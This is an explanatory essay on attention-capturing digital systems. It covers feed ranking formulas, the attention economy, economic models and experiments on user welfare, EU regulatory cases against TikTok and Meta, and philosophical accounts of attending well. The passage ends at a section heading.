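# Value-sensitive and socio-technical design of attention-capturing digital systems

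## What are attention-capturing systems, and how do they regard their users?

An attention-capturing system is a digital product designed or meant to draw and hold people's attention. Social media feeds and short-video apps such as TikTok are the clearest examples, but phone notifications and some chatbots also qualify. Most of these products are free to use, and their owners make money in the attention economy, the market in which services gather people's attention and sell access to it, mostly to advertisers.

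Designers and researchers who want to build such products differently draw on two older bodies of work. Value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues began in the 1990s, takes account of human values throughout a technology's design. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) adopts that field's definition of a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". What a person values can differ a good deal from what they click on. Socio-technical design treats people, organisations, rules and machines as one system, because each shapes how the others work. Both approaches start from how current products work, and the ranked feed is the best documented of these products.

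### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is the software that selects and orders the items in each person's feed, usually by predicting how that person will respond. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy compared Facebook, Reddit, TikTok, X and YouTube for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and describe a similar pipeline in all five. The software picks candidate items from a large stock, ranks them, and combines them in a feed with advertisements and anything else the company wants to insert.

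The initial selection of posts has to be fast and can be rough. In the notes to the published code of its For You feed, X (2026) names two main sources of candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from strangers that a similarity search finds using the user's past responses. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and anything from a blocked account. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability of many possible responses, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering over the post, muting its author and reporting it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that the model bases its predictions on how similar users responded to similar posts, relying mainly on records of past behaviour. He roughly estimates that someone who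 spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves more than half a million such records.

The predictions then go into one number, the ranking score:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

A post's score is the sum, over all the responses a user might make, of each response's probability times its weight. A machine-learned model predicts the probabilities, but the company's engineers choose the weights, giving negative weights to responses such as blocking or reporting. The software sorts the posts by score, shows the top ones and records what the user does. The model uses that record in its next predictions.

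An example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a platform gives a reply a weight of 10 and a like a weight of 1, ignores all other responses, and has two posts to rank.

| | Probability of a reply | Probability of a like | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, an angry argument | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.05 = 1.05 |
| Post B, a friend's long essay | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.40 |

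The argument comes first, although the user is four times as likely to like the essay. Nobody at the platform has to prefer quarrels for this to happen. With equal weights the essay would win by 0.22 to 0.15, and the order flips once a reply counts for more than 1.875 times as much as a like. (The probabilities are generous. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.)

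The 10-to-1 ratio is realistic. X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of that code, gives a weight of 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, while copying a post's link has 40 times the weight of a like. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will respond in that way, not the number of likes or replies the post has already collected. Rare responses also need large weights to have any noticeable effect. A rumour that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong for both reasons, because it came from dividing one weight by another.

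X's code also corrects the scores. It quadruples the reply weight for original posts when the author and the user follow each other. In the invented example, this would raise the friend's essay to 1.00, still just below the argument. The code also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it. If the argument came from such an account, its score would drop to 0.79 and the essay would rank higher.

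The weights also change. When Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, it kept the weights separate from the code because it adjusted them so often, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023). Mick, an X user who follows each release, reported in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by about the start of December 2026 the like weight was 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had risen from 43.2 in August to 55.72.

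Companies want revenue and users who come back, and they use replies and likes as a proxy for both. Narayanan explains that nobody can trace the effect of one post in one feed on either of those goals. Engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time, can be measured immediately for every post. How a company sells advertising affects which kind of engagement it favours. Video platforms typically charge advertisers by the view, so they have reason to want long sessions, whereas Facebook and X more often charge for actions such as clicks, which makes active users worth more to them.

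The stand-in can be inaccurate. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Clickbait thumbnails spread across the site, and the company switched to expected viewing time. In *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported a study that found X's algorithm wrongly counts outrage as interest. The example of the two invented posts is similar.

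### The interface around the ranking

The design of the screen that displays a ranked list affects how long people stay. Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom, so the feed has no last page to stop at. It depends on the ranking, because few people would keep scrolling through posts that no longer appealed to them. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user acts to stop it. Notifications bring people who have closed the app back to a newly ranked feed.

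Pull-to-refresh lets users request new posts by dragging the feed down. Critics often compare the gesture to pulling a slot machine's lever, because users cannot tell beforehand whether anything good will come up. On X, refreshing may bring up little that is new. JOPR found that for three minutes after a request, the system can reuse the pool of posts it has already scored.

Some of these interface features also supply data to the ranking model. TikTok shows one video at a time and moves on only when the user swipes, so it can measure how long that person was willing to watch each video, as Edelson, Haugen and McCoy point out for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Platforms can also use the interface to apply what psychologists know about habit and impulse, whereas the ranking model, according to Narayanan, has very little of that knowledge built in and mostly finds patterns in behaviour.

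More prompting does not always benefit even the company. Facebook found that sending extra notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. Most tests of design changes are far too short to detect such a reversal. Researchers have since catalogued many more of these techniques, but knowing these four is enough to follow most arguments about feeds.

### From scarce attention to an attention economy

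The idea that attention is scarce predates digital feeds. Herbert Simon, who would win the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, set it out in a 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". He began with neighbours who had bought their daughter a pair of rabbits. Just as a world rich in rabbits soon runs short of lettuce, he argued, information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Many writers have quoted his line that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", including Conversable Economist in *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015).

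Simon was writing about how to run organisations, and *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, still cites his remark in that setting, to describe the problem of allocating attention well among too many sources. He advised organisations to conserve attention, and argued that a computer helps them do so only if it takes in more information than it puts out.

Thirty years later, the management writers Thomas Davenport and John Beck treated scarce attention as a business resource. Their book *The Attention Economy* (2001) calls attention the new currency of business and defines it as "focused mental engagement on a particular item of information". A person becomes aware of an item, attends to it, and then decides whether to act. The ability to steer people through those steps is worth money to a firm.

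*Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2025), a manifesto against this way of thinking, quotes passages that show the book's tone. Davenport and Beck concede that the sociologist Charles Derber, a critic of attention-seeking, is probably right about the damage, but they describe themselves as "realists, not social critics" and ask how an enterprising person can take advantage. The manifesto is hostile to the book, and it acknowledges that no single book can represent a whole discourse. Still, feeds came to run on recognisably the same commercial idea, collecting attention where Simon had wanted machines to spare it. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy write that by the mid-2010s platforms could no longer rely on new users for growth and needed to earn more from each user, which gave them reason to hold people longer or get them to do more.

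### Machines and people together

Nobody can work out a feed's effects from its code alone. The classic explanation comes from a study of coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist, of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described what had happened when British pits mechanised. Under the older methods, two or three men who had chosen one another worked a short stretch of coal face, did every task on it and set their own pace. The new "longwall" method used mechanical cutters and conveyors along a face up to two hundred yards long. Managers divided the job among about forty men on three shifts, and each shift did only its own part and depended on work by men it hardly met. Output fell short of expectations, and men missed work, fell ill and blamed the other shifts.

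Trist and Bamforth attributed this to the way work was organised, rather than to bad machines or bad workers. The new equipment had arrived with a way of working that broke up the small groups through which miners had coped with danger and uncertainty underground. Later Tavistock studies in the Durham coalfield found that teams using similar equipment did better when they shared out the tasks among themselves. This research produced the term *socio-technical system* and the principle that designers have to work out the social and technical parts together, because the best machine and the best work rota, chosen separately, may work badly together.

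Facebook had a similar difficulty with its ranking formula. In 2018 the company wanted to show more posts from friends and family and fewer from brands and media, so it began scoring posts by what it called "meaningful social interactions", with a reshare weighted 30 times as heavily as a like. Instead, posts that provoked outrage gained reach. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that the high comment weight rewarded publishers who post divisive material to draw comments, though the leaked documents behind this account are not enough to settle the question.

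Narayanan argues more broadly that the question of whether "the algorithm" or "the users" cause such effects is badly posed, because the two produce them together. The engineers had adjusted a number, and people who wanted an audience changed what they posted in response. The system also extends beyond the people who post and scroll. Stray and colleagues count people who never use a platform among those whose values its designers should consider.

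### Three pictures of the user

Anyone who designs or criticises such a system has some picture of its users, and Bombaerts and colleagues contrast three. Davenport and Beck see an economic user, a market participant whose behaviour shows businesses how to win their attention. Lawmakers who want to restrain that market see a holder of legal rights; the manifesto's example is the European Parliament's resolution of December 2023 on addictive design, which asks for real choice and autonomy for consumers. The manifesto proposes that designers see "moral subjects in a shared world", people who hold and revise values, answer for their conduct and can attend well or badly to others, and whose values and habits of attention the system helps to form. In the example of the two invented posts, someone who replies to the angry argument has, as an economic user, shown a preference that the feed should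 keep serving. As a rights-holder, the same person can demand an explanation of how the ranking works and a way to switch it off. Treating that person as a moral subject means also asking how a daily supply of such arguments affects their character, and considering the friend whose essay they never saw.

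## Why not treat users simply as customers or as holders of rights?

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, an approach they call revealed preference and trace to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. On this approach, if someone could have closed an app but watched another ten videos, the videos were worth more to that person than anything else they could have done with that time.

This argument is better than critics of social media tend to acknowledge. It doesn't require anyone to judge what other people should enjoy. It relies on decisions that have consequences, which answers to a pollster do not. Feeds are also easy to leave, since most users have paid nothing and signed up for no fixed term. If users later say they regret the time, a defender of this view can reply that people complain about many things they keep choosing, and can ask how critics know what users want better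 than users do. The most damaging replies come from economists and computer scientists who accept much of this argument but examine what choosing to scroll involves.

### Two selves and one feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host. A guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips, so the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it. But the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been kind. The host cannot tell from how fast the bowl empties whether the guest would welcome a refill.

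Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. An impulsive self (the paper's "system 1") reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self ("system 2") looks ahead and cares how the whole session turns out. Items arrive one at a time, and four quantities govern what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is what the time spent on one item would have been worth elsewhere.
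- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items bring it nothing.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the person goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The paper calls this "moreishness".

The reflective self can leave the app only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app, with a realistic idea of what the impulsive self will do.

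A case simpler than the model itself shows the basic problem. Suppose each item is worth 1 to the user, the best other use of the time is worth 2, and the user opens the app out of habit and then continues after each item with probability p. The average session lasts 1/(1 − p) items. When p is 0.5, the average session is 2 items, and the user loses 2 because each item is worth 1 less than the alternative. If the company's engineers raise p to 0.9, the average session grows to 10 items and the loss to 10, while the company records a fivefold rise in engagement and may well consider it a success.

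In the full model nobody would open that app, because the reflective self would see that it was a bad bargain. But the same trouble can arise with an app that is worth opening. Kleinberg and colleagues derive these averages:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

user's gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the reflective self wants, and the second covers the items that come after it has had enough, each of which wastes time worth W. The table applies the formulas to some invented feeds, with v = 3 and W = 1.

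| Feed | q | p | Average session (items) | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| More moreish still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The average session grows from three items to five whether the feed becomes more moreish or stays interesting for longer. But the user's gain falls from 3 to 1 in the first case and rises from 3 to 7 in the second. A company that measures only session length cannot tell these two changes apart.

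When p is 0.8, the user gains nothing. Any further increase makes the app not worth opening, so the average session drops from six items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if engineers change only p, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero gain. The company would see engagement climb steadily until people suddenly quit "cold turkey". This happens in real life too, and Kleinberg and colleagues remark that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

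Some moreishness can be good for people. Content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable, so the paper lets v rise with p. If v is 3 + p in the example above, with q at 0.5, the user does best when p is about 0.29. Sessions are longest when p is about 0.85, where the gain is again zero. Engagement can be a misleading measure even when the impulsive self plays no part, because a long series of instructional videos may keep people watching longer than one short video that would have answered their question.

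Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that has no profit motive and whose only goal is to make its users happy. It fails because it infers what users want from what they do. If they are right, a company that replaced advertising with subscriptions could still make the same mistake. This result is theoretical, though. The model draws items independently from an unchanging stock and leaves out how past use changes what users later want. It shows that users can have longer sessions without being happier, but not how often this happens.

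### What people do when they can set limits, or leave together

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure the gap in their 2022 paper, "Digital Addiction". In the spring of 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. In a separate random draw, they gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily time limits, with no payment for using it.

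The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the money stopped, the same people still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Using the apps less for a while had evidently made people want them less, which economists call habit formation. The limit-setting tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks.

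The smaller effect is harder to reconcile with treating users simply as customers. Nobody paid these participants to use the tool, and people whose choices already matched their wants would have no reason to restrict themselves. By fitting an economic model to the results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the model as well as the measurements, and the participants were volunteers in the first months of a pandemic. If it is right, more than two-thirds of use has other causes, so the experiment gives little support to the view that scrolling is mostly compulsion.

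Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth found a different problem, which better self-control would not solve. In "When Product Markets Become Collective Traps", a 2023 working paper, they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If everyone else stayed, students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. Economists would ordinarily treat those sums as the value the apps provide, and they look like strong evidence that users are satisfied customers.

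The researchers then asked students how much they would value having the other students at their university deactivate along with them. The average student would now *pay* $28 to have everyone, themselves included, off TikTok and $10 to have everyone off Instagram. By this measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the product existed.

The two sets of prices are consistent. A student who quits alone still lives among people who use the app, and misses the jokes and the invitations. Part of the $59 is compensation for being the only one absent. Staying on TikTok shows that a student prefers it to leaving alone, but not whether the student would rather TikTok did not exist. The dollar amounts are best treated as rough, because students are an unusually tightly connected group and few of them have probably ever faced a choice like this. But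 the reversal from demanding money to offering it is large, and it appeared for both products.

### How much of this economics can absorb

Economics can accommodate both findings. Economists call harm that people do to their later selves an internality and harm that they do to others an externality, and they have remedies for each, from self-imposed limits to taxes and collective rules. A company can therefore still treat users as customers, but it needs a more sophisticated account of what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, so on their account, serving customers means satisfying those preferences.

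In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* (2020), the philosophers Clinton Castro and Adam Pham make a moral case against the attention economy itself, the market in which people exchange their attention for media. They apply two tests. The harm test is whether a market tends to lead to extremely harmful outcomes for individuals or society. The agency test is whether a market reflects or arises from weakened agency, regardless of outcomes. They argue that the attention economy gives cause for concern on both counts, and that governments should regulate it as they do other harmful, addictive products.

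An economist can readily accept the harm test, because it counts costs that the price leaves out. The agency test fits economics less well. Economists can treat a buyer's weak self-control as a reason to doubt that the purchase is evidence of benefit to the buyer, but Castro and Pham treat it as an objection to the market in itself, whether or not anyone ends up worse off.

The comparison with addictive products is disputable. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that standard theories of addiction describe how past use changes the body, and therefore what the user will enjoy later, whereas moreishness involves no such change. They add that online content need not be as harmful as cigarettes, for which a ban might be the best policy. The lasting effect of temporary payments in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment does suggest habit, but many habits are harmless.

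The customer picture faces a harder problem when a feed changes the reflective self, whose wishes all this work takes as the standard. Suppose that after a year of angry arguments on a feed, someone sincerely believes, even in calm moments, that ridiculing strangers is a good way to spend an evening. That person will not use a limit-setting tool and will report no regret. By their own standard, the feed is now excellent. Economists can model how tastes change with experience and predict the new ones, as Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy did in the theory of rational addiction that Kleinberg and colleagues cite. But someone still has to decide whether the old tastes or the new ones should measure how well the person is doing, and data about choices will not settle that.

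### A right to attention

Rights avoid this difficulty, because a right holds whether or not the person would be better off without it. Someone who keeps getting notifications while trying to work can object to them even if some turn out to be amusing. In a 2023 account summarised by Bombaerts and colleagues, the philosopher Bartek Chomanski holds that a right to attention consists of freedom from distraction and freedom to direct one's own attention.

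A right of this sort has practical advantages. It leaves people free to spend their attention on worthless things and gives officials no authority to rank pastimes. Courts and regulators can enforce it without first agreeing on a theory of the true self. It also applies to people whose interests would count for little in a cost-benefit calculation, such as a small group of vulnerable users on a platform that most people enjoy.

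A right to direct one's attention is easiest to apply to interruptions that nobody asked for. A feed is a harder case because the user opened it and can close it, so the company will reply that the user consented. A possible answer, based on Kleinberg and colleagues' model, is that the reflective self agreed to open the app, but the impulsive self may be the one that goes on to the fortieth video. The right does not settle whether consent to the session covers every item in it.

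In 2025 Mark Fortney, another philosopher, drew on Buddhist thought to argue for a broader right, under which people are also entitled to society's support in strengthening their capacity to attend. Bombaerts and colleagues connect the proposal to Amartya Sen's *Development as Freedom*, which discusses the idea that one person's rights can give others a duty to help. A school might honour such a right by teaching children to concentrate, and an employer might do so by keeping part of the day free of messages. It is harder to say who owes this support and how much they owe, and a court would struggle to rule that a company had supplied too little.

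European politicians have mostly worked with the narrower idea. On 12 December 2023 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on addictive design by 545 votes to 12, with 61 abstentions. Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider a "right not to be disturbed", which would have companies turn attention-seeking features off by design. It also recommended awareness campaigns and education in self-control.

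Bombaerts and colleagues call such efforts indispensable but "merely defensive". They object that the resolution leaves individuals with a huge responsibility for controlling themselves. They also argue that it still treats attention as a resource, as the attention economy does, and only transfers ownership from the company to the user. The complaint about self-control was a little unfair even then, since they acknowledge in the manifesto that the resolution treats switching features off by design as crucial. The Commission has since gone much further.

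### The European cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including through their recommender systems. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

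In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law. Its notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. The Commission argues that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode", which is close to Kleinberg and colleagues' impulsive self. It accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night.

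TikTok already offered screen-time tools and parental controls. The European Commission judged that the tools were too easy to dismiss and that the controls demanded extra time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to change "the basic design of its service", for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

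The European Commission published similar findings about Meta on 10 July in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), with more specific remedies. It thinks Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives some support to the demand for breaks. They treat a break as an item with little value and little moreishness, so adding breaks to a highly moreish feed can shorten sessions and leave the user better off. Breaks may change very little on a feed that is less moreish. The same reasoning counts against uniform rules on autoplay, because the effect of autoplay depends on what it plays next.

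The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok on 6 November 2026 went beyond the interface. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the company failed to deal properly with "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to someone's interest in, say, sadness or body image with more and more of the same. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. A single video about what someone eats in a day may do no harm, but the officials were concerned about hundreds in a row. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

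TikTok's "dispersion" measure is meant to break up runs of similar videos. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) found a mismatch in the evidence in TikTok's 2025 risk report. TikTok rated the risk from this kind of engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, based partly on figures for videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the removal figures cannot show whether users still get runs of permitted videos on the same theme.

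As a remedy in the November case, the Commission wants TikTok's ranking score to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). Officials told Martin that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before, and that they knew of none elsewhere that had. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate".

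These findings are all preliminary, so the companies can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. In mid-November TikTok still had to respond formally to the rabbit-hole case, as Amnesty International's Lisa Dittmer noted in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026). The rabbit-hole finding was the fifth preliminary finding in the proceedings against TikTok, and none of the five had yet had far-reaching consequences for the company, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). Isola told Stokel-Walker that earlier cases suggest a wait of a year or more.

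The legal footing is also uncertain. The Digital Services Act does not define addiction, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings "contestable" and treats the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic. EU lawmakers may soon provide a firmer legal basis. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that two Commission proposals, the KIDS Act of September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that they took this rule directly from the TikTok investigation.

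### Are rights still merely defensive?

The manifesto's charge about who carries the burden no longer fits the Commission's cases. The Commission dismisses screen-time tools as too easy to ignore and asks for infinite scroll to be off by default, so it is no longer telling people to control themselves. A default also addresses the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, at least in a small way. A student who switches off infinite scroll still has classmates who are on the app all evening. If the feature is off for all of them unless they turn it back on, the whole group may spend less time there, and each student may lose less by staying away.

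The Digital Fairness Act would move back towards the older approach. Its Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for using an app day after day, and some interactions with AI. It would largely require companies to provide an off switch, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), a critical assessment by an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. Of the respondents to its consultation who supported action on addictive design, 58% wanted the features off until a consumer opts in.

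Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners, which made a legal protection hard to use and then gave companies an argument against privacy law. The experimental evidence on an off switch is mixed. Participants in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's study used its limit-setting tool and cut their use by a sixth, so personal controls can help when people find them worth using. But those participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and the Commission found TikTok's own time tools ineffective. No personal control addresses what someone loses by being the only one to leave. The Act is still a proposal, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that neither Parliament nor the member states' Council has taken a position, so the default could change.

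The proposal also brings the rights-holder and the customer closer together than the manifesto's contrast suggests. It would clarify that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", so consumer law would protect users when they scroll as well as when they buy (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Act's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time.

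The November case against TikTok, the most ambitious of the three, has a similar limit. Replacing viewing time with explicit preferences would change what the recommender optimizes for, which is hard to describe as mere defence. But the goal would still be to give each user what that user wants, based on better evidence. This would help people whose scrolling habits conflict with their stated wishes, but not someone who has come to like ridicule and says so, or a friend whose posts that person no longer sees.

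The legal grounds for demanding these changes are also limited. The Commission alleges a risk to people's physical and mental well-being, so it has to show that a design does damage. It would have a much weaker case against a feed that left its users healthy and cheerful but indifferent to everyone around them.

Some advocates of rights want more than this. Dittmer calls for binding design standards, based on a clear vision of a safe platform, that companies would have to prove they meet. A March 2026 post on Verfassungsblog uses the first TikTok findings to begin a theory of digital well-being in EU law. Fortney's right to support also goes further. All three would need some account of what it means to attend well, and a legislature has reason to be wary of writing one. Rules against autoplay leave adults free to decide what deserves their attention, and many people who dislike TikTok's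 influence over that decision would not want a regulator to influence it either.

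## What does it mean to treat a user as a moral subject?

Suppose a user has come to enjoy watching strangers ridiculed on a feed, and says so even when calm. The feed satisfies this user's preferences and violates none of their rights. Explaining how it could still harm them requires an account of what it means to attend well. Philosophers have offered several since 2018. They locate the harm in different parts of the user's life, so they would ask designers for different things.

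### Three kinds of distraction

James Williams, in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), uses the word "attention" for all the abilities with which people steer their lives. Williams was a strategist at Google before he turned to philosophy at Oxford, and he had begun to feel distracted in a way that interruptions alone did not explain. He divides attention into three "lights":

- With the *spotlight*, people keep to what they are doing now. They lose it when a game sends a notification just as they get up to make tea.
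- By the *starlight*, they keep to the life they want to lead, following their longer-term goals and values.
- In the *daylight*, they work out what those goals and values should be, using capacities such as reflection, memory and reasoning.

Williams argues that people govern their own lives only if they can do all three. Companies in the attention economy compete by appealing to impulse, which weakens each of these abilities. Their products therefore threaten the user's will, which is more serious than wasting the user's time. He adds that the damage is also political, because democratic governments draw their authority from the will of the people.

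The idea of daylight owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that being a person involves caring about which desires you act on. For example, a smoker may wish they didn't want cigarettes. Kleinberg and colleagues measure a user's welfare by what the user prefers on reflection, whereas Williams asks whether the user still has the time and ability to form such preferences. His question suggests that the feed may have filled the spare moments in which the person who enjoys ridicule could have asked whether they wanted to be like that.

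Williams presents the three lights as a heuristic and says he is making no scientific claim. His most concrete evidence is about interruptions, after which, he reports, people take 23 minutes on average to regain their focus. For the starlight, he relies largely on his own experience. He had been inventing clever posts to get likes, and he calls this pettiness, the pursuit of a minor goal as though it mattered in itself.

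The evidence for lost daylight is weaker than it looks. Williams cites a Hewlett-Packard study in which distractions lowered office workers' IQ scores by ten points, and a University of Texas study in which the mere presence of a smartphone reduced people's working memory. Both studies describe effects that occur while the distraction is present, so they support his claims about the spotlight but do not show that people gradually lose the ability to reflect.

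Williams's examples are less neutral than his standard, which judges distraction by the user's own goals and so seems to avoid telling anyone how to live. He describes religious acquaintances in Texas who rejected a candidate in 2016 as morally unacceptable and later set that objection aside to win the election. He counts this as pettiness, but they may have thought hard and decided that the result mattered more. Even if he dislikes that decision, Williams would need to know how they reached it to show that they were distracted.

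The three lights also do not cover the case where the person who enjoys ridicule has thought about it carefully and still enjoys it. Their will is in good order, so if anything is wrong, it concerns the people they laugh at and the friend whose posts they no longer read.

### Attention as a moral skill

The philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar start from what people owe one another. They imagine a babysitter who stares at a phone all evening, oblivious to the child, who happens to put herself to bed and sleep soundly. A responsible babysitter might also have spent the evening looking at a phone, but while listening for noises from the next room. Although the outcome is the same, the first babysitter was negligent because they weren't paying attention to the child.

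Attention can go wrong in four ways on this account: in its object, its amount, its kind and its reasons. A swimmer who notices a drowning child but keeps thinking about lap times has the right object and too little attention. Someone who watches the child only for fear of a lawsuit has the wrong reason. The argument about recommender systems then goes like this:

1. People have duties of attention towards children in their care, friends and fellow citizens.
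2. Fulfilling these duties takes skill, which people acquire through practice.
3. Recommender systems now direct much of people's attention, and they select items for engagement. What is engaging matches what someone ought to notice only by coincidence.
4. People who leave a task to an automated system tend to lose the skill of doing it, and of checking whether the system does it well.
5. Recommender systems therefore misdirect people's attention and also threaten to make them worse at directing it themselves.

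The claim about skill is easiest to see in children. A small child stares at someone in a wheelchair, but adults have learned, from being told off and from other people's reactions, to notice what that person may need without treating the wheelchair as the most important thing about them.

Schuster and Lazar think that even a perfect recommender would not ensure that people pay attention for the right reasons. Suppose a feed reliably shows you a depressed friend's posts, and you read them only because they appear. If they stopped appearing, you would forget her. You are paying attention to the right person, perhaps for the right amount of time, but not out of friendship. By this reasoning, a platform that ranked a friend's long essay above an angry argument would get the essay read but would not make its reader a better friend.

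Schuster and Lazar acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. One simulation found that recommenders' results feed back into their later recommendations, so they push popular items to everyone and make users' experiences more alike. Other research found that people who often use several media at once are more easily distracted. The evidence on lost skill comes mainly from other kinds of automation, such as partly self-driving cars, whose drivers stop watching the road closely once the car handles most situations. Schuster and Lazar blame the platforms for refusing researchers the access that better studies would need. That criticism is fair, but the missing data still can't count as evidence for their conclusion.

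The comparison with driving is also inexact, because someone who buys an automatic car stops changing gear altogether, while someone who uses a feed for two hours a day still has colleagues, neighbours and perhaps children to attend to. The risk of losing the skill is probably greatest in friendships that people conduct mostly online. Losing a skill also doesn't always matter, since a mechanic with a proper chain tool no longer needs to know how to do the job with a hammer.

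As with the good life, most of these duties are hard to dispute. Few moral traditions deny that a babysitter should listen for the child or that friends should notice each other's distress. The civic duties are more contentious. Schuster and Lazar hold that Americans who followed the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 with glee failed in a civic duty. Their judgement depends on a commitment to democratic government, and a company that designed its feed around that judgement would be taking a political side, even if a defensible one.

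### A filter that asks what you care about

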